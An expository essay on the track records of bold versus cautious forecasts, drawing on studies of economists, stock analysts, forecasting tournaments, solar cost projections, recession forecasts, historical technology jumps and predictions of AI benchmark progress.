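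In a Harvard Business Review interview, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) said that the economist who correctly predicted the most extreme outcomes, six of them, had the worst record in the survey. That economist's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Denrell also described Sung Won Sohn, who came closest to the actual outcome in the last period studied because he expected high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. Sohn said the idea came from a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the previous two periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

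In two laboratory experiments, too, the people whose wild bets paid off were on average the worst predictors.

A forecast could count as "extreme" while being fairly close to the average. If the average forecast for inflation is 2%, a forecast of 2.5% counts. A critic on Daily Speculations, the investor Victor Niederhoffer's website, objected that three years was a short period and that the correlation was partly built into the measure. Someone who often strays from the average will catch more surprises and also make larger errors.

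The second complaint is only partly right. An economist with better information than the others would also predict more surprises but make smaller errors, so the correlation could have been negative. The positive correlation suggests that most of the extreme forecasts came from something other than better information. The short period is a more serious problem. Three years of quarterly surveys contain only about a dozen rounds, and everyone in a round forecasts the same outcome, so one unusual year could have produced much of the result.

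### Stock analysts who left the herd

*Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* (Clement and Tse, 2005) found that they did not, in a study of American analysts' forecasts of company earnings from 1989 to 1998. A forecast counted as bold if it was above both the consensus and the analyst's own previous forecast, or below both. Any other forecast counted as herding. For example, if the consensus is $2.00 a share and an analyst's last forecast was $1.80, a new forecast of $1.90 is herding, while $2.05 or $1.70 is bold.

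The bold forecasts were more accurate than the herding ones. Analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they had been accurate before, had more experience, worked for a larger brokerage and followed fewer industries. The herding analysts' revisions also better predicted their remaining errors, which Clement and Tse took as a sign that these analysts had not put everything they knew into their forecasts.

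*Local versus foreign analysts forecast accuracy* (2021) found that local analysts in seven Asian markets were more accurate than foreign ones, and that their advantage came from their bold forecasts.

Clement and Tse's definition of boldness ignores distance, so it treats a forecast of $2.05 as being as bold as one of $5.00. *Analyst Forecast Revisions and Overconfidence* (Michel and Pandes, 2013) measured distance, using American analysts' forecasts from 1985 to 2012. It compared each forecast with the previous month's consensus, divided the gap by the share price, and called the largest 20% of gaps each month extreme and the smallest 20% modest. The extreme forecasts were almost five times less accurate than the modest ones. Their accuracy fell further for companies that were hard to assess, such as those with volatile earnings or few analysts following them.

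That doesn't show that the analysts were wrong to leave the consensus. Companies in trouble attract extreme forecasts and are hard for anyone to predict. Extreme forecasts also became more common in the 1987 crash and the 2007–08 crisis. An analyst who reacts to a disastrous announcement may end up far from last month's consensus but much closer to the truth. A fairer test would compare each analyst's error with that of the consensus they left.

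Michel and Pandes have some evidence that doesn't depend on this comparison. Among hard-to-assess companies, shares with extreme forecasts later returned 0.58 to 0.76 percentage points a month less than shares with modest ones. Investors who followed the extreme forecasts would have lost out, which fits the idea that the analysts who made them overrated what they knew.

### How far should a forecast move from the average?

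A simple model can explain why leaving the consensus helps some forecasters and hurts others. Suppose the consensus forecast for a company's earnings is $10 a share, and actual earnings typically differ from it by about $1. An analyst's own research produces an estimate of $12, which contains some real information about the company (the signal) and some error (the noise).

The reliability of the estimate, *r*, is the share of its variation that comes from real differences in earnings:

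*r* = variance of earnings ÷ (variance of earnings + variance of noise)

If the noise is typically $0.50, *r* is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25), or 0.8. If the noise is typically $2, *r* is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2. The best forecast moves only the fraction *r* of the way from the average to the analyst's own estimate:

best forecast = average + *r* × (own estimate − average)

Statisticians call this shrinkage. It is needed because earnings of $11 are much more common than earnings of $13, so an analyst whose research points to $12 is more likely to have overestimated a company earning $11 than underestimated one earning $13.

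The table shows what happens with good and poor research. Typical errors are the square root of the average squared error.

| | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best forecast when the analyst's research points to $12 | $11.60 | $10.40 |
| Typical error of an analyst who always makes the best forecast | $0.45 | $0.89 |
| Typical error of one who publishes the estimate unchanged | $0.50 | $2.00 |
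| Typical error of one who copies the consensus | $1.00 | $1.00 |

An analyst with good research loses little accuracy by publishing their estimate unchanged, and would lose a lot by copying the consensus. An analyst with poor research who publishes their estimate unchanged does twice as badly as one who does no research. Publishing an estimate unchanged does as well as copying the consensus when the estimate's reliability is 0.5.

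This fits both studies. The analysts who made bold forecasts in Clement and Tse's data were experienced and followed few industries, which should make their private information more reliable. In Denrell and Fang's account, the economists who foresaw extreme outcomes tended to overreact to signals. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* quotes Fang as saying that such irrational forecasters are more likely to make these calls. A signal such as one visit to a jeans maker is a fairly unreliable guide to a country's inflation rate. In the model's terms, these economists published estimates with a reliability of 0.2 as if it were 0.9.

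The model also provides a rough equivalent of calibration for point forecasts, which is useful because neither the economists nor the analysts stated probabilities. When analysts forecast earnings $2 from the consensus, they moved the right distance if earnings ended up $2 from it on average. If earnings ended up only $0.40 from it, the analysts moved five times too far, even if they had the direction right.

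A forecaster's reliability is hard to judge, and past accuracy can be a poor guide to it. In *Classifying Forecasts*, Drake, Moon and Warren (2024) ranked the analysts who covered each company by accuracy every quarter, and found that the analyst's identity explained only 5.6% of the variation in the ranks. In a field like that, a reader will learn more from how predictable the quantity is, and from whether the forecaster could have private information, than from the forecaster's record on that company.

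### Why a bad forecaster can look like a prophet

One analyst in the table has research with a reliability of 0.8 and always makes the best forecast. Another has research with a reliability of 0.2 and publishes it unchanged. If earnings and noise follow bell curves, their records on very high earnings, above $12, look like this.

| | Good research, best forecast | Poor research, published unchanged |
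|---|---|---|
| Share of earnings above $12 that the analyst foresaw | 40% | 57% |
| Share of the analyst's forecasts above $12 that came true | 71% | 7% |
| Typical error | $0.45 | $2.00 |

The poor analyst correctly predicts more of the big successes because they predict so many, making about 13 wrong forecasts above $12 for each correct one. Anyone who looks back at the successes to see who predicted them will pick this analyst. If the two types of analyst were equally common, 59% of correct forecasts above $12 would come from the poor type, so a correct extreme forecast would be mild evidence of bad judgement.

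Whether a successful bold prediction signals competence depends on how many forecasters overreact. In a field where most of them shrink their estimates properly, a correct extreme forecast would be evidence of skill. Denrell therefore went too far, as a general rule, when he said in the interview that successful bold predictions don't signal competence at all and that even two of them are probably a fluke.

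Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) used a simulation in *Forecaster's Dilemma* to show how far this can mislead people. They generated 10,000 outcomes with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The "perfect" forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance, the "extremist" knew the same but added 2.5 to every forecast, and a third forecaster always predicted zero.

| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, largest 5% of outcomes |
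|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always zero | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

Across all outcomes, the extremist did about four times worse than the perfect forecaster and three times worse than someone who knew nothing, but on the largest 5% of outcomes the extremist did best.

The largest outcomes averaged about 2.1. Much of their size came from unforeseeable luck, so the perfect forecaster's predictions for them averaged only about 0.7. The extremist's predictions averaged about 3.2, which was also wrong but happened to be closer.

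If the public checks forecasts only after a disaster, the winning strategy is to predict disaster every time. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. They point to the attention economists received for predicting the 2008 financial crisis, and to an earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009. A court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison over the lack of a warning, though the scientists were later acquitted.

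Grouping forecasts by what the forecaster said, rather than by what happened, avoids this problem. Outcomes averaged 1 when the perfect forecaster said 1, but they also averaged 1 when the extremist said 3.5, which reveals the extremist's bias. Clement and Tse sorted forecasts by boldness before looking at accuracy, as did Michel and Pandes. Denrell and Fang's correlation starts from extreme outcomes, so it is a good warning against trusting people for their famous successes but weaker evidence about everyone who departs from the consensus.

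Grouping forecasts by outcome can still show how often large changes take people by surprise, for example by counting the share of recessions that economists failed to predict. That share can't show whether the economists were bad forecasters, because someone who predicted a recession every year would have missed none.

For probability forecasts, Lerch and colleagues recommend scoring rules that give extreme events extra weight but still reward honest forecasts. They saw no obvious way to do this for forecasts of a single number.

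### What do contests and publicity reward?

Some forecasters have good reasons to exaggerate. Denrell gave the example of television sports pundits, for whom drawing an audience matters more than being right. Denrell and Fang chose the Wall Street Journal's economists partly because they had no incentive to be optimistic. But the survey ranked them, and the newspaper reported how Sohn had got his forecast right, so they had some incentive to stand out.

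A contest that rewards only the winner makes this worse. Suppose a forecaster is slightly behind the leader with one question left, and both think the event has a 10% chance. If both say 10%, the gap stays the same and the leader wins. Saying 90% gives the forecaster a 10% chance of overtaking the leader, but makes their expected Brier score on that question much worse. The forecaster's best chance of winning is therefore to give a forecast they believe is wrong.

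Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found that Metaculus tournaments with cash prizes for the top few places gave forecasters an incentive to be too bold. They also found that some scoring rules encourage timid forecasts. Where a website adds up each person's advantage over the crowd, someone who knows nothing about a question can gain by copying the crowd's forecast. These copies make the crowd's forecast slower to respond to news.

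Stock analysts compete in a similar way for bonuses and for places on an annual list of "All-Stars". At one leading investment bank, All-Stars earned 61% more than other analysts. In *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, Yin and Zhang tested whether this competition affects forecasts, using data from 1991 to 2007 and Clement and Tse's definition of boldness. Analysts who were behind partway through the year were more likely to become bolder in the rest of it. The odds of becoming bolder were 15–25% lower for the top-ranked analyst than for the bottom-ranked one, and the effect was stronger near the end of the year.

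A failed bold forecast hurts an analyst's reputation more than a failed forecast close to the consensus, but an analyst who is already behind has less reputation to protect, and the salary is fixed. Yin and Zhang also found that the extra boldness of analysts who were behind was less informative than that of analysts who were ahead. Readers therefore have reason to discount a bold forecast more when its author badly needs to stand out, whatever the subject.

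*Do Sell-Side Stock Analysts Exhibit Escalation of Commitment?* finds that when analysts make a quarterly earnings forecast far from the consensus and it turns out wrong, they adjust their full-year forecasts less than analysts who had stayed near the consensus. This makes them less accurate on average. They don't seem to have a financial reason to do it, so they may find it hard to give up a view they have defended.

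### Why averaged forecasts are often too timid

The consensus can also be predictably wrong. Suppose five analysts study the $10 company separately. Their estimates average $12, and each has a reliability of 0.2. Each analyst correctly shrinks their own estimate, so the published forecasts average $10.40. But the five independent estimates together have a reliability of about 0.56, so the best forecast from all of them is about $11.10. The consensus is therefore about 70 cents too low.

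Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, proved a general version of this. If forecasters are each calibrated but their forecasts differ, any weighted average of those forecasts is underconfident, meaning too close to the base rate. Medians tend to be underconfident too. In examples with simulated and real data, Satopää and Ungar improved averages by pushing them away from the base rate, which statisticians call extremizing.

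Shrinking allows for the noise in one person's raw estimate. If people shrink their forecasts before they are averaged, the average ends up shrunk too much, because each person allowed for noise that averaging mostly removes. Extremizing the average corrects for this.

So a forecaster who goes further than the consensus isn't necessarily overreacting. In the example above, a sixth analyst who knew what the other five knew would forecast $11.10, which would look bold next to a consensus of $10.40.

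Forecasters who depart from the consensus can also improve it without being especially accurate themselves. Drake and colleagues used a statistical method to sort analysts' revisions from 2010 to 2017 by how they weighted public information. "Contrarian" forecasts moved against other analysts, while "independent" ones gave little weight to any public information. Adding an independent forecast improved the accuracy of the consensus four times as much as adding a "quant" forecast, which relied mainly on company fundamentals. If everyone instead ignores their own information and copies the first forecast, the consensus is no better than that forecast, as *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* points out.

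Many people extremize probabilities by moving them towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer, but this can easily push an average forecast in the wrong direction. Satopää and Ungar give the example of a place where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. That forecast should go up, not towards 0%, because the forecasters have found evidence that rain is more likely than usual.

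How far up the combined forecast should move depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. If two forecasters each say 30% for entirely separate reasons, the right combined forecast is about 42%. If both looked at the same weather map, it is still 30%.

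## How often do cautious forecasts miss large changes?

Cautious forecasts also miss large changes. Japanese experts predicted that livestock cloning would arrive in 2015, just before news of Dolly the sheep came out, and Tetlock's forecasters gave less than a 50% chance to most of the border changes that later happened. These misses get less attention than failed bold forecasts because people rarely remember a prediction that little would change.

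Forecasters who are too cautious keep making errors in the same direction, which they could have corrected. A single surprise doesn't prove excess caution, because even calibrated forecasters see some unlikely events happen. Researchers can check for repeated errors in forecasts of solar power and recessions, because there are enough of both.

### Solar power became cheap faster than the models allowed

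Climate researchers use computer models to study how the world could meet climate targets, and governments rely on the results. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) compared 2,905 projections from nine modelling teams with the actual change in the cost of building solar power between 2010 and 2020. On average, the teams projected that the cost would fall by 2.6% a year, and no projection reached 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection amounts to a 23% fall, while the actual fall was 80%.

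The 2,905 projections came from nine teams and concerned one technology in one decade, so they are much weaker evidence than 2,905 independent forecasts would be. But the International Energy Agency's projections of solar costs were also consistently too high, even in its scenarios with the fastest technical progress.

Way and colleagues blame limits that the modellers added by hand. Many models include a "floor cost", a level below which the price of solar cannot fall. Actual costs have repeatedly fallen below these floors, and Way and colleagues knew of no evidence to support them. Without any limits, a model may project solar panels being installed faster than anyone could build them, but the limits all push the projections towards higher costs and slower growth.

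Modellers can reply that they intended these figures as projections, not forecasts. Their projections for mature technologies such as fossil fuels have also been better, so the problem seems specific to technologies that were changing fast.

Experts who did intend to forecast also predicted too little change. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared the 2019 costs of six energy technologies with forecasts from experts and from four simple models that extended past trends. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the middle estimates were too high for five of the six technologies, whichever method produced them. The trend models' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The experts were therefore overconfident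 even though they predicted less change than occurred.

Meng and colleagues warned against generalising from six related technologies over ten years at most. They suspected that government policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector, so the forecast errors may have a common cause.

Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues found in *Are we too pessimistic?* that later cost projections for solar, wind and batteries, taken from 40 studies, were still too high. pv magazine reports that battery prices fell to about $175 per kilowatt-hour by 2020, when even the most optimistic projections were around $250. Most forecasts for 2050 range from $60 to $360, but some recent bids are already at or below $60.

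Experts may also forecast cautiously because they fear ridicule. Gambhir, an energy researcher, told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in ten years, even though solar had just had one.

### When "it will slow down" is the bold forecast

A forecast that a steep trend will flatten is bold in the size of the change it predicts, even if most experts agree with it. Way and colleagues estimate that solar, wind and battery costs fell about 10% a year over several decades. The table applies that rate to something that cost $100 in 2010. The comparison is rough because the 10% estimate includes data from after 2010.

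| Forecast made in 2010 | Cost in 2020 | Multiple of the average projection | Multiple of the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs stop falling | $100 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Average projection (2.6% a year) | $77 | – | 2.2 |
| Costs keep falling 10% a year | $35 | 0.45 | – |
| What happened (15% a year) | $20 | 0.26 | 0.56 |

A forecaster who expected the 10% fall in costs to continue would have looked reckless next to the modelling teams, though that forecast only extended the trend of the previous decades. The teams' forecasts were close to predicting that costs would stop falling, which would have been a sharp break with that trend.

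Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, shows how much a slowdown assumes. It ties cost to the total amount ever produced:

cost = *a* × (cumulative production)^(−*b*)

Each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by the same percentage, say 20%. Solar energy output has grown by 44% a year for 30 years. At that pace, cumulative production doubles about every 1.9 years and costs fall by about 11% a year. For costs to fall by only 2.6% a year, growth would have to drop from 44% to about 9%. A cautious cost forecast can therefore imply a sharp slowdown in demand growth, which is a bold forecast.

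No market can grow by 44% a year for ever. Nuclear power grew about as fast in the 1970s as solar has recently, then levelled off, so a forecaster who expected it to slow would have been right. Gambhir thought shortages of materials might also stop the fall in solar prices, and prices did rise in early 2021 when polysilicon became expensive. But the slowdown had still not come by May 2026, when Woodwell Climate (2026) estimated that solar prices had fallen by 14% a year over the previous decade.

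Trends make a good default only if they usually continue. Researchers tested this on 50 technologies by picking past dates, extending each trend using only the data available then, and comparing the result with later costs. Way and colleagues report that across roughly 6,000 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, the errors were about as large as the method predicted. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six forecasting rules on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law did best. Technologies that failed early probably left too little data to be included, so these results may make trends look more reliable than they are.

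The same default counts against many optimistic forecasts. Way and colleagues note that the costs of most technologies have stayed roughly flat after inflation. Carbon capture has been in commercial use for 50 years without getting cheaper, so a forecast that its costs will soon plunge is bold relative to the data, even if many experts share it.

### Why economists miss recessions

Recessions happen often enough to measure how frequently forecasters miss them. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, studied forecasts of annual economic growth in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They defined a recession as any year in which output fell, which gave 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years (12%), and checked whether the average private-sector forecast had been below zero.

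| Date of forecast | Recessions forecast (of 153) | False alarms (of 1,153 other years) | Share of recession forecasts that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 38% |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 44% |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 76% |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 78% |

Growth forecasts made in April for the following year were right 89% of the time, while the bolder forecasts of recession were right only 38% of the time. But forecasters missed 148 of the 153 recessions by predicting growth. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) did about as well, correctly forecasting six.

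Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could have a record much like this one. Suppose growth averages 3%, follows a bell curve and drops below zero in 12% of years. Suppose also that forecasters can predict a quarter of the variation a year ahead (a reliability of 0.25 in the terms used for stock analysts). Their best single forecast would then be below zero in only about 1% of years. Over 1,306 country-years, these forecasters would predict about 12 recessions, get about 7 right and miss about 150. The real forecasters predicted 13, got 5 right and missed 148.

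Part of the problem is that a single number doesn't show the risk. An economist who sees a 30% chance of a recession will usually still forecast growth, and a reader given only the growth figure can't tell that the risk has more than doubled.

Forecast revisions are better evidence of excess caution. If forecasters fully adjusted to news as it arrived, their last revision would not help predict the next. An and colleagues found that when the average private forecast fell by one point between October and April, it typically fell by about another 0.35 points by the following October, so the first cut had been too small. Upward revisions followed the same pattern. For the IMF, the further change was 0.21 points. The private figure may be higher partly because it is an average, and an average can respond too little to news even when no individual forecaster is too cautious.

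An and colleagues could not detect this pattern within recession years, when forecasters revised their forecasts much faster. But the forecasts made in April of those years were about two points too high on average.

Forecasters also missed booms. In years when growth was more than one standard deviation above a country's average, forecasts made that December were still about 1.5 percentage points too low. Choosing years by their outcome exaggerates such errors (the forecaster's dilemma), but most of the year's growth had already happened by December.

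An and colleagues offer three possible explanations for missed recessions. Forecasters may lack the information to foresee a recession, they may fear that a false alarm will hurt them more than a correct call would help, or they may be slow to accept news that contradicts their beliefs. Because forecasters also missed booms, An and colleagues leaned towards the first explanation, but they did not test the three against one another.

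### How often does progress jump?

Solar costs fell along a fairly steady curve, so extending the curve would have been a good forecast. Other technologies jump far off their curves. The research group AI Impacts looked for such jumps, or discontinuities, in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) to help judge whether AI progress might contain one.

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved suddenly. Some came from questions on Facebook and Quora and from a cash reward for good examples, and the researchers found others by searching for graphs with abrupt changes. They investigated those with usable data, a total of 38 trends in about 21 areas, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

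The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that had been rising by two units a year, stood at 600 five years ago and is 800 today. It has made 100 years of progress in 5, a jump of 95 years. Jumps of at least 10 years counted as substantial and jumps of at least 100 as large. A researcher also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out, and if it was, called the jump robust.

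| | Substantial | Large | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 of 38 (53%) | 15 of 38 (39%) | 12 of 38 (32%) |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) traces the 14 large, robust jumps to ten events: the Pyramid of Djoser, the giant steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental ballistic missile, and a high-temperature superconductor. Explosives took about a thousand years to become roughly four times as powerful for their weight, and then the first atomic bombs were more than 2,000 times as powerful as earlier explosives.

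Many of the jumps were in features that few people cared about for their own sake. Measures such as ship size and building height averaged 4.6 substantial jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for other measures. An engineer willing to sacrifice cost or accuracy can beat a record by a wide margin. The Great Eastern ran at a loss for years, and the Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. Jumps in overall usefulness may therefore be rarer.

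Several jumps came from steady progress that affected the record only after it passed a threshold. Aeroplanes grew steadily faster, but they couldn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liners. Grace thinks that someone tracking the speed and range of rockets could similarly have foreseen the jump that long-range missiles brought. A forecaster who studied only past records would have missed both jumps.

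Jumps also tended to mark the start of faster progress. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking.

### What base rate does this give?

On average, each trend had a large, robust jump about once in a thousand years. At that rate, a given trend has about a 1% chance of jumping in the next decade. A forecaster who always says "no jump" will almost always be right about any one trend, but among 100 independent trends, at least one will jump in about 10% of years. Large, robust jumps made up only 1.4% of new data points but accounted for 14% of all progress.

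AI Impacts warned that its figures are at best a loose upper bound, because the researchers had looked for jumps. The 32% is the share of promising candidates that jumped, so we can infer little from it about technologies in general.

Sempere tried to avoid this in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by using 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors were probably not thinking about jumps. Sempere judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't, and considered 12 of the jumps big (24% of the 50 technologies). If a third of those 12 would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, about 4 of the 50 technologies (8%) had a large, robust jump.

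A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts study compared its list with Sempere's. The study had examined seven of the technologies that Sempere thought had probably made a big jump, and had found a large, robust jump in three. Using three-sevenths instead of a third raises the estimate to about 10%. However, Sempere's judgements were quick and rested mostly on Wikipedia articles, and an encyclopedia's list is more likely to include inventions that changed a lot.

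The yearly rate is even less certain. Among technologies that jumped, Sempere found that the jump came an average of 1,055 years after the technology was first mentioned, or about 0.1% a year. Leaving out printing and counting from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if that was later, cut the average to 88 years, or about 1% a year. The rates differ tenfold because the first includes centuries of almost no progress.

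The shape of the assumed curve also matters. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead when measured against the even steeper curve that warships had followed.

These rates apply to claims that progress will suddenly leave its trend. They are a poor guide to large changes in general, because a fast trend can transform an industry without any jump, as happened with solar power. Even the printing press caused no robust jump in the number of books, though output went from doubling every 104 years to every 43. A low base rate is a reason to doubt a forecast of a sudden leap, but not a forecast that a fast trend will continue.

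### Rutherford, Fermi and the Wright brothers

Arguments about cautious experts usually rely on a few famous mistakes. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord recounts that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed harnessing atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, the day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and within four years he was running the first reactor. Wilbur Wright predicted that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother flew. Yudkowsky has used some of the same cases to argue that a breakthrough can look distant even to the people about to make it.

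Aird disputed the value of such examples in *Failures in technology forecasting?*. If Fermi meant a 10% chance, for example, his forecast may have been calibrated, and this may have been the one time in ten that the unlikely outcome happens. To find out, we would need a larger set of Fermi's predictions, chosen without regard to how they turned out.

The Rutherford case is less clear, because his dismissal seems to have spurred Szilard on. One reader of *Failures in technology forecasting?* replied that this makes the case a better example of unpredictability, since Rutherford could hardly have expected to provoke the discovery. That is a good point about Rutherford, but it doesn't address the objection about selection.

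People who have read widely on the subject disagree about which way experts err. *Futurism's Track Record* gives the impression that educated opinion almost always underestimates what will become feasible, while futurists expect it too soon. A reader replied that overoptimistic predictions are more common than conservative ones, citing Paul Milo's book *Your Flying Car Awaits*. Both could be right if the first describes what most people thought possible and the second describes what enthusiasts published.

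The famous cases show that leading experts can be badly wrong about something only a few years away. They don't show how often this happens, because people rarely quote cautious forecasts that came true, such as a forecast in 1967 that people would not be hibernating for months by 2000.

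## How have bold and cautious forecasts about AI turned out?

People have been predicting human-level AI for about 70 years, and early forecasters expected it far too soon. Since 2021, forecasters have more often underestimated AI progress than overestimated it. Predictions about jobs and the economy have a different record from predictions about AI's capabilities, so the two need to be judged separately.

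### The first predictions came decades too early

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, about 30 years later than predicted. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could do, but in 1985 they were still far from that.

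Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years away. For decades, people had been saying human-level AI was about 20 years away, and their older predictions had all failed.

This is a poor hit rate, but all 95 predictions were about the same event, so together their failures are little more evidence than a single failure. Predictions made around 2010 that put AI 20 years away can't be counted as failures until around 2030.

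### How far did forecasters underestimate AI's test scores?

Recent forecasts are easier to grade because many are about benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for measuring AI. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, set up a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks over the next four years.

Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that progress in the first year was faster than forecast on three of the four benchmarks. The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, was 6.9% when the contest began. Forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from high school to postgraduate level, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Progress was slower than forecast on the fourth benchmark, which tested recognition of images altered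 to fool the AI.

The MATH result came out on the last day of the forecast period and was four times as high as forecast. The previous record was about 7%, so if the result had come out a day later, the forecasters would have looked slightly too bold.

Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, to predict the 2026 MATH score. The 2022 score was already near the 75th percentile of that forecast, so Samotsvety had given only about a 25% chance that the 2026 score would be higher.

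Some forecasters learned from the surprise. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt compared the results for June 2023 with forecasts he had made a year earlier. The MATH score was at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU score at the 66th, about what a calibrated forecaster would expect. The Metaculus community did about as well. Forecasters on Hypermind, the site that ran the original contest, underestimated the MMLU score for a second year.

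A larger test began in 2022, when 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By 2025 the answers to 38 of its questions were known. The table gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI results that then occurred, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

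| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These averages are less bad than they look. If the percentages are the chances of a result at least as good as the real one, calibrated forecasters should average about 50%, because the real result should fall in the upper half of their range as often as the lower half. If the four results were independent, calibrated forecasters would average 24.6% or less about one time in 25, and 9.7% or less about one time in 1,000. The true odds are less extreme because better language models contributed to all four results, but the superforecasters still clearly expected too little progress.

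Participants overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the two groups had forecast $4.50 and $3.50, respectively.

In both fields, the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did. The more cautious superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on carbon removal and hydrogen, but less accurate on AI. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

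### Had forecasters caught up by 2025?

At the end of 2024, the AI Digest website surveyed 421 people on their predictions for AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with what happened.

| Question | When people forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
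| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

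The forecasts were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. The large underestimates of 2022 had mostly gone, so raising every forecast to correct for them would have made three of the five less accurate.

The respondents were unusually bullish, and half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Even so, they underestimated revenue by almost half, and they overestimated public concern by a factor of about three. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who came third, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue.

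Surveys of AI researchers go back further. In 2016 a team including Grace, who led the AI Impacts study of sudden jumps, asked several hundred of them when AI would have an even chance of reaching various milestones. Those surveyed expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026 and outperform people at every task by about 2061. GPT-4 was getting top marks in university economics exams by 2023, so the essay milestone came about three years earlier than forecast.

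In the 2022 survey, the forecast date for AI outperforming people at every task barely moved, to about 2060. A year later, after ChatGPT came out, it was 2047. A single 13-year revision could be a reasonable response to news, and it is too early to grade the forecast.

### Caplan's bets against dramatic claims

The economist Bryan Caplan has the best-known record of betting against bold predictions. He had won all 23 of his settled bets when Luu reviewed them. When he had won 20, Econlib, an economics website, judged that his bets had been at close to even odds on average.

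Caplan's betting record is one of the few that compare dramatic claims with the odds their supporters accepted. People who bet at even odds should expect to win about half the time, and Caplan's opponents won none. But Caplan chose the bets and could pick the claims that looked most exaggerated, so his record is better evidence about the claims he thought worth betting against than about bold claims in general.

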